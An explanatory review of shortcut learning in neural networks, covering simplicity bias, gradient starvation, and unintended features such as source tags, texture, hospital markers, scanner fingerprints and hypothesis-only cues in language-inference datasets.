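In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly using only the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

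A small example shows why training favors the simple feature. Suppose that feature $x_1$ equals the label $y$. Feature $x_2$ is 0 for one label, and for the other it is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. Each feature determines the label completely. The first training step changes each feature's weight roughly in proportion to the average of $y$ times the feature. That average is 1 for $x_1$ but 0 for $x_2$, because the positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel. The network therefore starts by learning $x_1$. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the same process over many steps, with the changes for the simple feature accumulating while those for the complex one fluctuate. Shah and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the weight on the complex feature barely moves from its starting value.

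One might expect the network to learn $x_2$ later, since it has plenty of time. But the early lead reduces the pressure to learn anything else. A common loss for classifiers is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, which is large when the network is confidently right. Each example's influence on the next step is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin $m$, the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the other label, has magnitude $1/(1+e^m)$. This is 0.5 when the network is undecided ($m = 0$) and 0.007 when $m = 5$. Once the network has learned to use grass to classify a photograph of a cow with a margin of 5, that photograph has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence on training, so the network learns little from it about what a cow's head looks like.

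*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. A gradient is the direction and size of the change that an example produces in a network during training. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of restraining a network's weights did not bring back the curved boundary.

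Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature less reliable, so that it could give the right label only 95% of the time, while the complex features were still always right. Networks continued to use only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. On the training examples they scored between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. Other networks of the same design could score 100%, so these networks weren't tied with the best solutions, and with any reasonable tolerance they fell outside the near-optimal set. A held-out test would have revealed the problem, but only to someone who knew that a better score was possible.

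Networks may use the complex feature more than these results imply. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the digits and photographs with a method that identifies a network's most important learned components, and found networks that do use the photograph.

This tendency to learn simple functions is called simplicity bias, but researchers measure simplicity in different ways. Some count the pieces of a boundary, while others measure how rapidly the output varies as the input changes. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that, by all of these measures, trained networks tend to be much simpler than their design permits. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour common patterns rather than simple ones, and that the common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple. If so, changing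 how often a pattern occurs should change what a network learns, even if the pattern remains equally simple.

### Shortcuts when the core feature is easy to learn

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) tested classifiers on tasks where the shortcut is no simpler than the core feature. A linear rule using the core feature always gives the right answer, while the shortcut is right only most of the time. The classifiers still relied on the shortcut, which the researchers trace to two properties of the data that they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

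Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. Suppose a linear classifier has to give every training photograph a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Many sets of weights do this, and if training continues for long enough, it approaches the smallest set. A classifier that uses only the animal needs large weights, because a few of the thousands of animals are hard to tell apart. If the classifier also uses the background to classify the typical photographs, the weights on the animal have to produce the required score on their own only for the exceptions. There are few exceptions, so they include fewer hard cases, and the classifier needs smaller weights overall.

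Let $r$ be the size of the animal weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the photographs. If the background is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, its weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{background}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With $r = 0.04$, the background weight is at least 0.6, so moving a cow from grass to sand lowers its score by at least $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. A cow that scored 1 on grass scores $-0.2$ or lower on sand, and the classifier outputs "camel". As the exceptions become more common, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper limit falls to zero, so the classifier stops relying on the background. The theorem assumes that larger datasets need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in two image collections but did not explain it.

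Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the animal feature always equals the label and the background agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the photographs. At the first step, the push on the background weight is proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. For $p = 0.99$ this is 0.98, close to the push of 1 on the animal weight. Later steps gradually correct this, but by then the gradients are small, so the background's influence relative to the animal's falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving this relative influence requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

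To isolate this effect, the researchers made two copies of a set of images. They added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other, then duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large as the second. Duplicates contain no new hard cases, so the geometry stays the same. Neural networks trained on the larger dataset were still more vulnerable when the shortcut changed. How often a pattern occurs therefore matters even when the shortcut and the core feature are exactly as simple as before, which fits the suggestion in *Position*.

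Nagarajan and colleagues show that linear classifiers on these easy tasks ignore the shortcut if the data have neither skew. They don't claim this for harder tasks or deeper networks, where they expect reliance on the shortcut to have other causes as well.

### A proof for a small nonlinear network

Until recently, proofs about shortcuts mostly covered linear models or simplified training methods. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The network has $d$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two inputs differ and $-1$ if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these two inputs alone gives any information about the label. The third input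 is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

Without the shortcut, such a network can learn XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than $d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that this many examples is not enough when the shortcut is present. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions, which is much worse than random guessing.

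Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output. In the second, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The core weights also grow, but the extra push they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 10 for a network with 100 inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend entirely on the shortcut. The third phase takes up most of the training. The typical examples have large margins and therefore little influence, which slows the growth of the shortcut weights and almost stops that of the core weights. This is another case of gradient starvation, and it provably persists for as long as the network would normally need to learn XOR.

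The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches and new examples at every step. Its most restrictive assumption is that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the exceptions must become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Only the third phase depends on this assumption. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the shortcut weights eventually stop growing and shrink, so the model may still learn the core feature.

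In simulations with 100 inputs, the network still failed to learn XOR when 10% of the examples were exceptions. With a large enough share, several hidden units began to learn it around step 500. The network kept the shortcut even then, with some units using the shortcut and others the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out a simplified case with a single hidden unit, in which the core feature grows at the rate

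$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

once the shortcut weight has settled. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1%, and 0.014 at 0.1%. In this idealised case, rare exceptions do eventually teach the network the core feature, but training may well stop first.

### Why more data can help and then hurt

The number of different training examples matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending a message. Imagine that someone has to send all the labels in a dataset to a person who already has the pictures. The sender can first describe a model that predicts the labels and then send only the corrections it needs. A label to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label that it predicted with near certainty costs almost nothing.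 Apart from a part that is the same for every model, the total cost for $N$ examples is

$$\text{cost} = L + N \times D$$

where $L$ is the length of the model's description in bits and $D$ is how many extra bits it needs per label compared with the true probabilities. $D$ isn't an error rate, although a model that makes more mistakes usually has a higher $D$. The theory predicts that a network will learn whichever model has the lowest total cost.

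Suppose there are three possible models. A shortcut model takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per label. A robust model that uses the core features takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.05 bits per label. A third model, which also detects clues to where each picture comes from and adjusts its answer accordingly, takes 5,000 bits and wastes none.

| Examples $N$ | Shortcut model | Robust model | Model that also uses clues to the setting | Cheapest |
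|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,050 | 5,000 | Shortcut |
| 6,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 5,000 | Tie |
| 20,000 | 4,100 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Robust |
| 80,000 | 16,100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Tie |
| 200,000 | 40,100 | 11,000 | 5,000 | Clues to the setting |

Up to 6,000 examples, the robust model's accuracy doesn't make up for its longer description. Between 6,000 and 80,000, it has the shortest total length in bits. Beyond 80,000, the third model has the shortest total, but it may fail in a setting that was absent from the training data. Adding data therefore helps at first and later hurts. The switch to the robust model would come earlier if the shortcut were less reliable. If the shortcut wasted 0.35 bits per label, the robust model's total would become shorter than the shortcut's at $900/0.3 = 3{,}000$ examples.

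Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was below 5, and colour was the shortcut. To test the later change, they drew the pictures from two settings in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. A pattern at the edge of each picture revealed the setting, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use it. They also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a classifier based on the digit's shape to 85% accuracy. Networks relied on the shape at medium dataset sizes and on the patterns at large ones.

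Across many versions of the two tasks, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976. This high correlation is less surprising given how the researchers measured description length. They estimated $L$ from how much data a network needs to learn each feature on its own, so a feature that takes many examples to learn counts as complex by definition. The experiment does show that these separate measurements also predict which feature a network uses when several are present. However, the networks changed features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

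### Whether simplicity bias is a fault

Simplicity bias is also a leading explanation of why neural networks work at all, which is one objection to blaming it. A large network could memorise the labels of all 10,000 cow and camel photographs and learn nothing that applies to new photographs. Simplicity bias makes this less likely, because a rule about animals or backgrounds is much simpler than a list of 10,000 answers. Marty and colleagues' example shows a second benefit, since it also delays when a network starts to exploit complicated clues to the setting.

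Simplicity bias may even correct mistakes in the objective. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with flawed feedback, suggests that a pretrained model may already have a good representation of what the feedback is meant to convey. Learning the intended behaviour could then be simpler than learning the errors in the feedback. As support, the paper cites experiments in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's faulty labels corrected some of the errors. By the same reasoning, this should work best when the errors have no simple pattern. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, simplicity bias would help the model learn the simple rule that longer is better.

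Training data often justify some reliance on a shortcut, but training can make a network rely on it more than the data justify. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of birds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for a statistically optimal classifier, which uses the background only as much as the data justify.

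These objections are good reasons not to try to eliminate simplicity bias. The bias still isn't safe, because it favors simple rules whether they are the intended ones or shortcuts.

### From toy data to large models

The proofs above concern linear models or networks with one hidden layer, and most of the experiments use artificial data. Separate pieces of evidence support applying these results to larger models, but none covers the whole argument.

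The evidence from image networks is fairly direct. For two collections of real photographs, Lim and colleagues measured how closely each possible labelling matched the patterns that a pretrained network learns fastest. Labels based on the shortcut matched better than the correct labels. The researchers had chosen these shortcut labels by looking at the network's own predictions, so the network unsurprisingly reproduced them, but that choice did not guarantee the closer match in the same way.

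Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some layers of image networks on data with a shortcut and other layers on data without it. In four designs, including a transformer, no single block of layers was responsible for the drop in accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing the core features. This is roughly what gradient starvation would produce, although the experiment did not test for it.

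Results for transformers more generally are mixed. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained several kinds of network to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, so that neither could replace the other. The networks learned both almost perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching a network the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. The pattern also appeared in transformers, but some combinations of design, optimiser and task reversed it. Because the networks learned both features, the result concerns how they store information and doesn't show that they would rely on a shortcut.

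*Sometimes less is more* (2026) compared transformers with plain layered networks on generalised versions of the XOR problem. The transformers had the stronger simplicity bias and struggled to learn complex but highly predictive features even with a lot of data. The plain networks improved much more as the data increased.

Language models also learn simple patterns first. *Position* reviews studies in which a model's predictions early in training reflect how common each word is, and soon afterwards which words tend to follow each other. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a language model's loss falls as soon as it picks up one useful cue, such as a familiar phrase, even if it hasn't learned the deeper features that would also predict the next word. Showing the model difficult examples more often made learning more even and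 lowered its loss on held-out text. A similar process could be part of why models that receive both images and text tend to rely on the text.

Pretraining complicates any prediction for large models. Marty and colleagues point out that a pretrained model already contains much of the structure that a robust solution needs, so the remaining description is shorter. If pretraining cuts the robust model in the example above from 1,000 bits to 300, that model overtakes the shortcut after about 1,300 examples instead of 6,000. But pretraining could also make the setting easier to recognise. If the third model's description shrinks from 5,000 bits to 1,500, that model overtakes the robust one at 24,000 examples instead of 80,000. A pretrained model might therefore abandon simple shortcuts sooner but also start to exploit complicated ones sooner.

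## Unintended features in image recognition and medical AI

Researchers can test directly what an image classifier relies on by cutting a suspected feature out of a photograph, or pasting it into another, and checking whether the label changes. Such a test gives stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy at a new location, as with the wildlife cameras, because two locations usually differ in many ways at once.

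### A source tag, hurdles and blue borders

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a pretrained neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. The objective rewarded both for naming the objects in each photograph, and both scored well on the held-out test.

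To see what the classifiers used, the researchers divided each score $f(x)$ among the pixels of the picture, so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

For horses, the network's largest shares fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse pictures.

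The researchers then removed the tag from the pictures, which greatly lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" score but left the network's almost unchanged. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Since most horse photographs had no tag, this classifier must also have used other features. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its pixel maps by similarity and found several strategies for recognising a horse. One used the horse and rider, and another used wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. The classifier might therefore do well on untagged pictures of showjumping and badly on a horse alone in a field.

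The neural network also relied on an unintended feature. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The network used this blue to recognise aeroplanes, although it was added during preparation and wasn't part of the original scenes. Its output changed strongly when the researchers filled the borders differently. They had missed this when they looked through the pixel maps by eye.

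### Texture against shape

Labels also don't specify whether a network should recognise an object by its shape or its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed each picture to people for a fifth of a second and gave the same pictures to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, and the other three networks chose it 57% to 83% of the time.

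The ImageNet training objective rewarded correct labels, and small patches of a picture are nearly enough to get them. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a modified version that could only combine evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The modified network's top five answers included the correct label for 86.4% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% after ordinary ImageNet training. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of image distortion they tried, except blurring. ResNet-50 could therefore learn to rely on shape, but ordinary ImageNet training had not made it do so.

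Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image. The texture also often included recognisable contours, such as parts of chairs. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have encouraged them to choose shape.

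Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, converted pictures to greyscale to remove colour, and disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

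| Weakened cue | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Overall shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Shape of parts | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

The pieces in the 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches available to the modified network in the 2018 study. A network that used only the texture inside such patches should lose little accuracy when the pieces are shuffled, but ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. This suggests that it was using larger structures, although the artificial edges between the shuffled pieces may also have lowered its accuracy. The texture result also has a weakness, because smoothing left about half of the texture in place by Burgert and colleagues' measure. A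 network might do much worse with no texture at all.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on hybrid pictures after removing the borrowed texture from the background only. Shape scores rose substantially, by about as much as they do after training on repainted pictures. The original score therefore depends partly on how much of the picture the texture covers.

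Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a hybrid picture contained. They also criticised the score for using only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original pictures and 0.49 on the team's own, cleaner ones. However, their test measures how well a network recognises each cue in its pure form, using categories chosen for a distinctive shape or texture, so it doesn't show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted.

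The 2018 measurement still describes how those networks classified the hybrid pictures, but the broader claim that they depended mainly on texture in ordinary photographs now looks doubtful. Networks with basic training still depend much more than people do on the shapes of small parts. The cue that networks depend on most also varies with the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, weakening the texture reduced its accuracy much more than it did for everyday photographs. Removing colour caused a large drop in accuracy on most of their medical image collections.

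### How a network can recognise the hospital

In medical images, the unintended feature is often a trace of where or how someone took the image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The objective rewarded neural networks for matching labels from radiologists' reports. These labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its labels also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

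The researchers measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

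Much of the higher figure could have come from recognising the hospital. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. Let $q_1$ be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and $q_0$ the same share among the other X-rays. The model ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. If both come from the same hospital, the scores tie, which counts as half:

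$$\text{AUC} = q_1(1-q_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[q_1 q_0 + (1-q_1)(1-q_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q_1 - q_0)$$

About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai, so the formula gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind, which uses no information about the patient's lungs.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have hidden the source, since most regions of an NIH X-ray were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

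A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have done so. To test this, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in all five but varied the rate at each hospital. The third column below comes from the formula above, and the last two are the researchers' measurements.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
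|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on new X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on, but this improvement never carried over to X-rays from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital to predict pneumonia, a shortcut that the data favoured.

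The table provides weaker evidence that the shortcut made the model worse in Indiana. There were only 39 pneumonia cases there, so the uncertainty ranges for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. The model trained on all the original data had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone, so 0.815 in Indiana was no worse. The shortcut's most obvious effect was to inflate the combined test score. Adding the same amount to the score of every X-ray from one hospital doesn't change how those X-rays rank against each other, but it does make the predicted risks wrong.

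Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they later looked through the images.

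### COVID-19 models and the source of the X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few X-rays of infected patients were available. Some researchers took all their positive cases from one collection and all their negative cases from another. In the formula above, this makes $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$, so a model that recognises only which collection an X-ray came from has a perfect AUC of 1, and the data contain no exceptions from which it could learn that the collection is the wrong feature.

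Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington tested models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They followed the published methods and trained hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The university's Allen School (2021) reports that the models did well on new images from the original sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. Even a perfectly accurate model would fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing when there are equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

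The researchers then looked for the cause. Maps of the regions that most influenced the models sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also text, arrows and the corners of the image. The patient's position mattered too. The researchers used a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the original models. Swapping the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray also affected the models' answers. Changing the network's design made little difference, but changing the data made a large one.

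The researchers had expected models trained on images from a single region to be less likely to learn shortcuts, but these models also performed worse on outside data.

DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

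A fall in accuracy on new data doesn't alone show that a model relies on a shortcut. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered almost another year of the pandemic. The model might have relied on something that changed in that time, or the later patients might have been harder to diagnose. To tell such explanations apart, researchers need a test like DeGrave and Janizek's marker swap, which changes one feature of the image and leaves the lungs unchanged.

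### Ink marks and chest drains

Some unintended features are traces of a doctor's judgement, such as the ink marks around skin lesions that D'Amour and colleagues discuss. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier work on a model for telling melanomas from harmless moles. When there were markings nearby, the model rated several harmless moles as more suspicious and labelled significantly fewer harmless moles correctly. Such a model could lead to healthy people having surgery because someone had already marked their skin.

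The melanoma paper itself kept photographs with surgical markings. Its model had to distinguish early from invasive melanomas, and since both types needed surgery, the ink was less likely to indicate which type a lesion was. The paper notes that some risk remains, because doctors might be more likely to outline the lesions that look worst.

Chest drains cause a similar problem, but the errors are more dangerous. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air. Zech and colleagues note that these tubes appear in many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, so a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

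Testing at another hospital might not reveal that a model relies on the tube, because doctors there insert the same kind. Testers would have to score the model separately on treated and untreated patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients who shared a broader label.

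### Two scanners of the same model

Using identical equipment everywhere may not avoid these problems. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four scanners of the same model used for photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They found that each scanner left its own traces in the images, from causes such as broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in laser energy.

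They then used images of 295 people's calves from two of the scanners. About half had peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict blood flow to the legs. The researchers corrected the images for the known differences between the scanners, but a network could still identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. Even from a 3-by-3-millimetre patch of tissue, its AUC was 0.98 when it had images at several wavelengths of light. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

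To find out whether a disease model would use the scanner, Bender and colleagues selected training sets with different correlations $\varphi$ between scanner and disease. If half the patients are ill and half the images come from each scanner, then $q_1 - q_0$ in the formula above equals $\varphi$ when ill patients are more common on the first scanner. A model that uses only the scanner then has

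$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \varphi)$$

At $\varphi = 0.5$ this is 0.75, almost as good as diagnosing the disease from the tissue. A negative correlation of the same size helps the model just as much, because it only reverses which scanner has more ill patients.

Models trained with a correlation of $-0.5$ did well on test images with the same or a stronger correlation, but did steadily worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed. They tended to label patients from one scanner as ill and those from the other as healthy. This bias was visible even with a correlation of 0.25 in either direction, where the scanner alone predicts illness with an AUC of only about 0.63. As the correlation grew stronger, the models also put more weight on areas above the skin, which contain scanner noise but no tissue. Models trained with no correlation performed about equally well on both scanners.

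The researchers created these correlations on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that any hospital's diagnostic model has failed in this way. The two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, which may explain some of the difference between their images. But the correlations were not extreme. A study that recruits most of its patients at one clinic and most of its healthy volunteers at another could easily produce a correlation of 0.25 or more.

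### Models that keep their accuracy at a new hospital

Models don't always perform significantly worse on X-rays from a new hospital. In Zech and colleagues' study, the network trained only on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana. The network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the study could easily have missed a real drop.

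A larger and more recent example is a system in clinical use that predicts which patients are at risk of delirium, a sudden state of confusion, partly from the notes that staff write about them. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports that engineers developed the system at Mount Sinai Hospital and then ran it live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining. Its AUC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second, although the patients differed in age, ethnicity and rates of existing dementia. The study covered 33,095 admissions.

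After Morningside introduced the system, the average monthly share of patients in whom staff detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. The patients from before and after the change differed in age, so the system may not explain the whole increase. About three in four of the patients the system flagged did not have delirium. This is consistent with an AUC of 0.91, because most patients don't develop delirium, and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The study did not find that patients went home sooner or had fewer complications.

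The result is good evidence that the model transfers between these two hospitals, but weaker evidence that it relies on the features its designers intended. Both hospitals belong to the same health system, so their staff may write notes similarly. If nurses use certain words once they suspect delirium, a model could learn those words and remain accurate at both hospitals while adding little to what the nurses already know.

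## Unintended features in language models

Researchers can test a language model, like an image classifier, by changing its input. They can delete, reorder or replace words. Much of the early evidence of unintended features comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

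### Labels that one sentence gives away

In natural language inference, the label describes how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate, so a model given only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of the examples in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and about 53% in MultiNLI, a more varied one. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

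The cues came from how researchers had collected the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one hypothesis was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose, such as providing for her family. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dogs" with "animals".

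The most accurate of three models that saw both sentences was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, but on only 72.7% of the rest. Some of the rest may be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on cues in the hypothesis. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't remove such cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict the labels of machine-written examples from the hypothesis alone.

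Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether current models use these cues. They deleted every noun from both sentences. The bamboo hypothesis would become "A is not taking for any of her", which says very little but still contains "not". They then calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

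Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, one third for this task. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on the original MultiNLI sentences. Without nouns, it was still right about 68% of the time, which gives an $R$ of 63. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, its $R$ was 29.

The models may have seen MultiNLI during training and recognised the damaged sentences. To rule this out, the researchers built new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the others. When they kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes "not", the seven models they tested did better on the examples without those cues.

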